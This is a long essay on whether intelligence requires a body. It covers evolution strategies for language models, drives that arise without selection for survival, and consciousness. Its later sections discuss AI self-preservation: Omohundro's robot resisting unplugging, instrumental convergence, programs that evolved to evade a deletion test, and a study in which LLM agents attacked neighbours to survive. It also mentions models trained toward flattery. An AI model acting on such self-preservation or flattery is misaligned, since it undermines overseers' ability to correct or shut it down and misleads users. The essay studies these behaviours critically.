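A programmer can also mutate the language model itself. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a model in each round and added small random changes to every weight in every copy. They scored the copies on a task and then combined all the changes into one new model, giving more influence to the changes that had scored well:

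θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Z_i ε_i

Here θ is the list of weights, N the number of copies, ε_i the random direction in which copy i moved, Z_i its score relative to the others, and α the size of the step. For example, a weight of 0.500 might be nudged up to 0.501 in one copy (ε = 1) and down to 0.499 in another (ε = −1). If the first copy scores better, with Z = 1 against −1 for the second, the average of Z × ε is 1. With α = 0.0005, the weight moves to 0.5005.

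The task was to combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, improved from solving 0.1 per cent of the puzzles to 14.4 per cent, while standard reinforcement learning got it no higher than 0.5 per cent. A model with 7 billion weights improved from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent.

This result is surprising because thirty random directions cover very little of a space with billions of dimensions, and researchers had long assumed that evolution could not handle so many weights. Gan and Isola (2026) offer an explanation in *Neural Thickets*. They randomly changed the weights of trained models and found that a good share of the variants of a large, well-trained model are better than the original at some task. Such variants are extremely rare for small models. Picking the best of many random variants and combining their answers by vote worked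 about as well as standard training methods.

Evolving a language model from random weights takes much larger populations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) evolved a small one in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, using as many as 262,144 variants at a time. The model still learned from human text.

### What human text carries over

The argument that intelligence does not need a body is that these systems have the kind of breadth Legg and Hutter's standard requires, but no body beyond an input-output loop. They prove theorems, repair software and complete freelance projects.

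The obvious reply is that the models learned from people who had bodies. People spent thousands of generations handling objects, finding their way around and watching one another, then wrote down much of what they learned. A model trained on that text can learn what they found out without having the same experiences. AlphaEvolve benefits in the same way, because a random mutation usually breaks a program, but a model trained on millions of human programs suggests changes that a competent person might make. *Neural Thickets* extends the point to weights, since random changes to them produce something useful mainly when the model is already well trained.

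The mathematical results also build on human work. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT lists 92 references. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, while working on the invariant subspace problem, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result published a month earlier and changed how the construction's blocks fit together. OpenAI's result addressed a question that human mathematicians had posed.

However, the models cannot have copied the answers, because no one had them. The three announced human proofs had even reached the wrong conclusion. The text supplied concepts, methods and the question, much as it does for a graduate student. She would not get far either if she had to invent the theory of Hilbert spaces herself. Inheriting knowledge is a normal part of being intelligent. The objection has force only because the student, unlike the model, could have learned some things without text.

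The force of the objection depends on what "needs" means. It doesn't support the claim that intelligence needs a body to operate, because the model now uses its knowledge without a body, wherever that knowledge came from. A supporter of that claim can still argue, as *What General Intelligence Requires* does, that metabolic cost is part of what intelligence means, so whatever Claude has is something else. But then the claim no longer predicts that a bodiless system will fail at any task, and a programmer who wants theorems or working software can ignore it.

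The evidence so far is against the claim that intelligence arises sooner with a body. Language models became useful general problem-solvers before any robot or simulated animal did, contrary to what Ma and Narayanan expected. But these models started with text from the internet, which already contained the product of a long embodied history, so their success tells us very little about whether a body speeds up intelligence that starts from nothing.

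The objection is strongest against the conclusion that intelligence can arise with no bodies anywhere in its history. Human bodies may have been necessary for intelligence to develop, even if it can now exist without them. A language model whose training begins with human text cannot settle this question, however capable it becomes.

### Can there be thought without senses?

Some philosophers would say that the models' success is irrelevant, because manipulating words is different from thinking. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues against the view that nothing can think unless its thoughts connect to the senses. His argument uses a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created in mid-air who sees and hears nothing and does not even feel his own limbs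 touching. Avicenna held that this man would still know that he existed.

A pure thinker, meaning a being that thinks but has no senses, could count, follow a proof, and notice that it was thinking, though it could not know what red looks like. If such a being is possible, a machine's lack of senses does not prove that it cannot think. Chalmers does not conclude that language models think, since they may lack something else that thought requires. Senses might still help a great deal in practice.

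The best reply starts from how words get their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Some words must therefore get their meaning from outside the dictionary, and people get it by seeing, touching and handling the things those words name.

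Only a small number of words may need to be connected directly to the world. Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, treated dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1 per cent of the words are enough to define all the rest. This supports both sides of the debate. Once a few words are connected to the world, language can convey nearly everything else, which would explain why models learn so much from text. But someone has to connect those few words first, and in human text, people with bodies did that.

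George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that even mathematics grows out of bodily experience. On their account, people understand addition through putting objects into piles, sets through containers, and limits through movement towards a place. An operator that moves points around a space also sounds like something a creature with a body would think of. If Lakoff and Núñez are right, Claude's proof uses ideas that came from having a body, and Chalmers's pure thinker would never have had those ideas.

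I find this more persuasive as history than as a requirement.

A proof checker accepts Claude's argument by applying formal rules that don't refer to piles or places. Whether anything could discover such an argument without a history of dealing with piles and places is an open empirical question. Chalmers's thought experiment doesn't address it, because he asks whether a pure thinker could exist, not how one might come about.

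Defenders of grounding have also made predictions about performance, and those have done badly. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two stranded people. When a bear attacks one of them and that person asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has only encountered the words. Language models now routinely answer questions like this. Their success does not refute the claim that the answers mean nothing to the model, which is much harder to test.

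### Learning from interaction

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton give a different reason for wanting more than text. They argue that a system that imitates people will struggle to go beyond what people know. A model trained on ideas from 5,000 years ago might explain the physical world through spirits, and one trained on ideas from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. To find out that Newton was wrong, it would have to make predictions, run experiments and look at the results.

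"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn over long periods from the consequences of their actions, with rewards that come from the world instead of from a person's opinion of the answer. Its example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The human proofs were about a thousandth of the total, but AlphaProof built on them to generate the rest.

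Silver and Sutton's argument supports the need for interaction, which doesn't require a body. A proof checker and a computer's operating system both respond to what an agent does. Silver and Sutton also include robots and laboratory instruments among the things an agent might use, and physics and medicine surely require some contact with the physical world. But a telescope connected by cable would provide such contact without giving the agent a body.

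### Starting without human data

To test whether intelligence can arise without help from embodied people, researchers have to leave out human knowledge. Several projects have left out some of it.

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with a "soup" of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a typical string contained two or three instructions among bytes that do nothing. The simulation repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves again. It had no fitness score and, unlike Ray's Tierra, no hand-written ancestor.

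In 40 per cent of runs, self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over the soup. They appeared even when the researchers switched off random mutation, so the strings must have produced them by rewriting one another. The programming language also mattered. In one very simple language, no self-copying program arose by itself, although the researchers could write one by hand. The programs that did arise were good at copying but showed no sign of learning or solving problems, which is roughly where Tierra began.

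*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used an explicit score to pursue a more ambitious goal, evolving learning algorithms from empty programs through random mutations and a list of basic mathematical operations. Like Real's earlier work on image classifiers, it discarded the oldest program in each round. Evolution produced small neural networks and a way to train them by gradient descent, then added refinements that human researchers had also found, such as averaging the weights during training. The best algorithm did slightly better than a hand-designed network of similar size.

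No person wrote those algorithms, but their fitness depended partly on telling apart photographs that people had taken and labelled, so human vision still influenced selection.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no human games. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and later dropped some of them. This is excellent evidence that great skill can arise without a body or human examples, but the skill is limited to one game, whose rules people supplied.

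For something more general, the problems have to vary. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model set its own. It writes a short program and asks for the output from a given input, for an input that would produce a given output, or for the program itself from a few examples. Running the code shows whether an answer is right. The model earns a reward for solving problems and another for setting good ones, which is

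1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This keeps the problems hard but possible, which is what Hillis wanted from his evolving test cases.

After training only on problems it generated itself, a model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on tests of coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The gain was larger in mathematics, although the training used only code. The "zero" in the paper's title refers to this stage of training. The model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, without which it could hardly have generated sensible problems.

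| System | What it began with | What people still supplied | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Computational Life* | Random bytes | A programming language | Programs that copy themselves |
| *AutoML-Zero* | Empty programs | Mathematical operations and labelled photographs | Small neural networks and a method for training them |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random play | The rules of Go | Play far above human level in one game |
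| *Absolute Zero* | A trained language model | Human text and a programming language | Better general coding and mathematics |

The only system in the table with broad abilities is the one that started from human text. That fits the objection, but the projects also differed in computing power and in the variety of their problems. Nobody has given a soup of random bytes nearly as much computation as goes into a leading language model, or problems as varied as the ones people write about.

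No one has reached general intelligence without human data by using simulated bodies either. The walkers of Gupta and colleagues and the foragers of Bejjani and colleagues cannot do anything resembling the work on the Remote Labor Index. If the fact that no one has succeeded without human data counts against doing without bodies, it counts just as much against simulated bodies.

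## Motives when survival is not selected

An agent evolved without human text would get both its motives and its abilities from selection. In animals, selection for surviving and breeding produced hunger, fear and the pursuit of status. The programmer's agents never had to survive or breed, so they might want none of the things animals want.

### How drives evolve

A drive is a lasting tendency to seek or avoid something across many situations. Implicit fitness can produce a drive where none existed. In the grid world of Bejjani and colleagues, each forager senses how much energy it has left. The first networks are random, so this reading affects behavior at random. Foragers that happen to eat more when the reading is low should starve less often and leave more copies, so over the generations low energy comes to trigger eating.

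Fear can evolve in the same way if agents can sense an attacker in time to retreat. For status-seeking to evolve, agents have to meet repeatedly, remember one another, and get more food or mates when others give way to them. The foragers evolved to attack, but they had no memory, so they could hardly have evolved to care about rank.

Even when fitness is implicit, selection favours survival only if it leads to more copies. In simulations by Werfel and colleagues, selection favoured organisms with an inherited tendency to die, because their deaths left food for their offspring.

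Suppose the programmer runs each agent on a set of puzzles for a fixed time, records its score and copies the highest scorers. Nothing an agent does affects how long it runs. A mutation that made an agent resist being switched off would not change its score, so selection would neither spread nor remove the mutation. Such a trait could still become common by chance, or as a side effect of a trait that raises scores.

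A programmer can select for survival by accident. Gupta and colleagues' simulator ended an attempt when a walker fell, so a walker that stayed up had longer to earn reward. Simione and Nolfi scored prey robots on how long they avoided capture. Neither kind of agent could die, but both scores rewarded something like self-protection. To avoid selecting for survival, the programmer must also keep agents from influencing the copying. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to stop replicating when they detected the test that decided whether he would delete them. This behaviour could evolve without any wish to live, because the programs that behaved this way were the ones that remained.

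### Animals and ghosts

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. Natural selection gave animals strong innate drives for power, status and reproduction, along with ready-made responses such as fear, anger and disgust. Living in groups made them devote much of their brainpower to allies and enemies.

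Language models first learn to imitate human text. Training on problems then rewards them for working out what task they face and how to score on it. Companies also compare versions on many users and keep those that people return to, which favours flattery. Karpathy writes, figuratively, that the resulting model "deeply craves an upvote". The real tendency to flatter shows that a system can have motives without being selected for survival. The programmer's agents might similarly evolve a strong tendency to look for whatever earns marks.

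Karpathy had earlier said, in an interview that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that developers are building "ghosts" instead of animals because the models come from imitating people, not from evolution. He also thought developers should make them somewhat more animal-like over time. Agents evolved on tests alone would be neither animals nor ghosts, since they would have an evolutionary history but would not have struggled to survive or learned from human text.

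Karpathy also argues that animals are pushed towards general ability because they face many tasks and failing at any of them can kill them. A language model can be excellent at one task and poor at an easier one because failure has no consequence as drastic. This is a good argument for strict and varied selection, but the programmer can provide that without putting the agents in danger. She could refuse to copy any agent that scores below a minimum on any one of many tests, as a livestock breeder does under independent culling.

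### Survival as a means to other ends

Self-preservation could arise even if selection never favoured it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has reasons to acquire computing power and money, and to resist anyone who wants it to play draughts as well. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives too, but they are means to winning at chess, and the robot has to work out that they would help.

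A small calculation shows when self-protection is worthwhile. Suppose that the robot expects to win G more games if it keeps running, but has a probability p of being switched off before it plays any of them. A precaution that removes this risk takes up time in which it could have won k games. The precaution pays if

p × G > k

With G = 100, p = 0.1 and k = 2, the robot gives up two wins to save an expected ten. Now suppose that, if someone switches it off, a backup copy will play the remaining games with probability q. The precaution then pays only if

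p × (1 − q) × G > k

With q = 0.95, the left side falls to 0.5 and the robot should not bother. A program that people can copy has less reason to protect its current self than an animal does, because an animal has no backup. Omohundro expects copies to want to preserve themselves anyway, because each can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. An agent that cares only about its current puzzle has a G of zero once the puzzle is finished, so it has no reason to keep running.

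Bostrom similarly argues that intelligent agents with very different aims will probably all seek to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and gather resources, a thesis he calls instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because it takes effort and they would likely fail. An agent that wants only to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

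Gallow then supposes that a perfectly rational agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out what the agent would choose. He finds no better than even odds that it will make choices that promote its survival, intelligence or resources. He does find biases towards keeping its present desires, leaving less to chance, and making choices that allow more choices later.

The bias towards later choices sometimes favours survival. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, while continuing to run lets the agent choose among three others. If its desires rank the four outcomes at random, its favourite has a 3/4 chance of being one of those three. But if continuing to run led to one outcome and the agent could choose among three ways of shutting down, the same reasoning would favour shutting down.

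Gallow's result weakens the claim that almost any goal leads to self-preservation. It is less reassuring about agents bred for intelligence, because their desires would not be random. Tests of general intelligence would have to include long projects, and an agent that anticipates interruptions will finish more of those projects. Selection for planning could therefore produce agents that protect themselves when that helps them complete a task. The programmer could weaken this motive by giving an agent full credit when it hands its work to a replacement, which makes q close to 1.

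### Language models that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language models the bodily burdens that the programmer wants to remove. They based their world on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple agents competing for resources. The agents lived on a 30 × 30 grid, and each saw a small area around it. Staying still used 1 unit of energy, moving used 2 and reproducing used 150, while each food source supplied 50. Agents could also share energy or kill a neighbour and take its energy, and they died if they ran out. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

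With plenty of food and no option to attack, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. The researchers then tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 under harsher conditions. In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, but warned that it would have to cross poison and would "die soon" if it did.

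| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Followed the treasure instruction despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

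On a safe route, every model except GPT-4o-mini followed the treasure instruction every time, and GPT-4o-mini followed it 50 per cent of the time. The "game" prompt added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts. The results in the table fit poorly with a general drive to survive, which should appear in both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always headed into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials when it was about to starve. Only GPT-4o put its own survival first in most trials of both tests.

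Avoiding the poison may not show concern for survival. Agents that followed the instruction advanced about 7 squares, compared with 14 for those on the safe route, perhaps because the poison killed them on the way. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure had no good reason to enter the poison.

The effect of the "game" sentence suggests that the agents were imitating characters in a story, because calling a situation a game changes how a character behaves but does not remove real hunger. The prompt also supplied much of the story by mentioning dying and killing and asking the agents for their "thoughts and feelings". One attacker wrote to its victim, "No hard feelings." The researchers found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording, but they report no version that left out death.

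Each condition also seems to have had only six trials, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If so, a difference as large as GPT-4o's fall from five attacks to one would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect.

The simulation could not have created a survival drive. Each new agent ran the same language model as its parent, and deaths did not change the model's weights, so the behaviour came from the prompt and earlier training. Masumori and Ikegami trace it to human text, which is full of reasoning about survival, and leave open whether it reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching. Imitation seems the better explanation, though an agent that imitates a desperate person may still attack as that person would. Agents evolved without human text could not acquire the behaviour this way.

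A clearer test would keep the rules but rename energy "tokens" and death "the end of the session". If a model tried as hard to get tokens as it had to stay alive, a lasting drive would be more plausible.

### Building in a need

A programmer can also give an agent needs directly. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews an approach based on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as its temperature and sodium level within a safe range. The agent earns reward by bringing its internal state closer to a target.

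Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, used this method to train a simulated four-legged animal that needed red and blue food. Its store of each nutrient had a target of 0, fell slowly over time, and rose by 0.1 with each ball of the matching colour. The animal died if either store went above 1 or below −1. Without food, a store at its target would run down to −1 in about five and a half simulated minutes. Apart from small penalties for effort and bad posture, the reward at each step was

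R = 100 × (d_now − d_next)

where d is the sum of the squares of the two stores. If red is at −0.5 and blue is at 0, eating a red ball reduces d from 0.25 to 0.16 and earns 9 points. If both stores are at 0, the same ball raises d to 0.01 and loses 1 point. The animal therefore has something like an appetite, because food is worth eating only when it is short of that nutrient.

Rewards of this form add up to a motive for staying in balance. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the total while the animal lives is

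100 × [d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)]

The starting value d₀ is fixed, so the animal can increase the total only by keeping later values of d small. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proved in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* that when reward means meeting bodily needs, seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals learned to walk and forage, and balanced the two nutrients over long periods as biologists have seen real animals do. Changing the weight on each need changed the balance. So hunger-like behaviour does not require a history of selection for survival, and a programmer can adjust it or leave it out. It does not require limbs either. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to an agent's ordinary objective when internal variables leave their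 preferred ranges. Its examples include heat and motor strain, but also the agent's uncertainty, which a program without a body could track just as well.

### Does an agent need something to lose?

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. They point out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. On their account, feelings tell an organism how well its body is doing, and a machine that had to keep itself in working order might acquire something similar.

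They suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robot could detect a cut and the damage would matter to it. In Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Tom Siegfried quotes their hope that such a robot's goals would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". To keep it from harming people, they would also give it empathy.

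Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) remark in *Need is All You Need* that a fitness function may cull a population of simulated agents without the agents appreciating it. They wanted an agent whose own thinking would get worse if it made mistakes, which selection alone would not provide. They therefore built a network that classified images of handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals the network could accept or refuse the effect of the digit it had just seen.

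The researchers then kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen pairs of digits, so that a nine might count as a zero. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the "needful" one. With a swap about every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the needful network kept improving.

This is good evidence that adjusting the learning rate helps when the world changes, but weak evidence that vulnerability does. In the algorithm as printed, the network's guess about a digit determines only whether it tries a higher or a lower rate on recent images. It adopts the new rate only if accuracy improves, so a wrong guess cannot harm the network. An ordinary program that tried higher and lower rates and kept the better one would probably do about as well, with nothing at stake. The experiments compared the network with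 one that had a fixed rate and one whose rate changed at random, but not with such a program or with standard methods for adjusting the rate.

Anyone who claims that robust behaviour needs self-maintenance has to explain why language models can keep working through long proofs and programming tasks without having to keep themselves alive. The models' goals come from training and from users. A programmer who wants problems solved can accept such goals, as long as they still guide the agent when its circumstances change.

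### Behaviour and feeling

An agent might pursue its goals reliably and feel nothing. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. Intelligence is broadly about what a system does, so a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as intelligence, although he allows that computers might be unable to achieve some biological forms of it. Consciousness is about whether a system experiences anything at all, and he doubts that computation is enough to produce it.

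Seth argues that a brain's primary function is to keep its body alive, which requires predicting and controlling quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen. He proposes that emotions and moods are how these predictions feel, which would explain why they seem good or bad in a way that seeing a cup does not. Staying alive also involves every cell, which constantly rebuilds itself, and he sees no clear point at which the living material stops mattering. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, published in Noema, he admits that he has no conclusive argument for this view.

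In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have those properties without being alive, they would not show that consciousness requires life.

On Seth's view, the programmer's agents would feel nothing with or without hunger and ageing, because a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. His view would therefore give her no reason to put hunger and ageing back. Removing them could remove feeling only if the right computation is enough to produce feeling and self-maintenance is part of that computation. Even then, she could not detect the loss from the agents' test scores. She might also prefer agents that cannot suffer, since her method creates and discards thousands of them.
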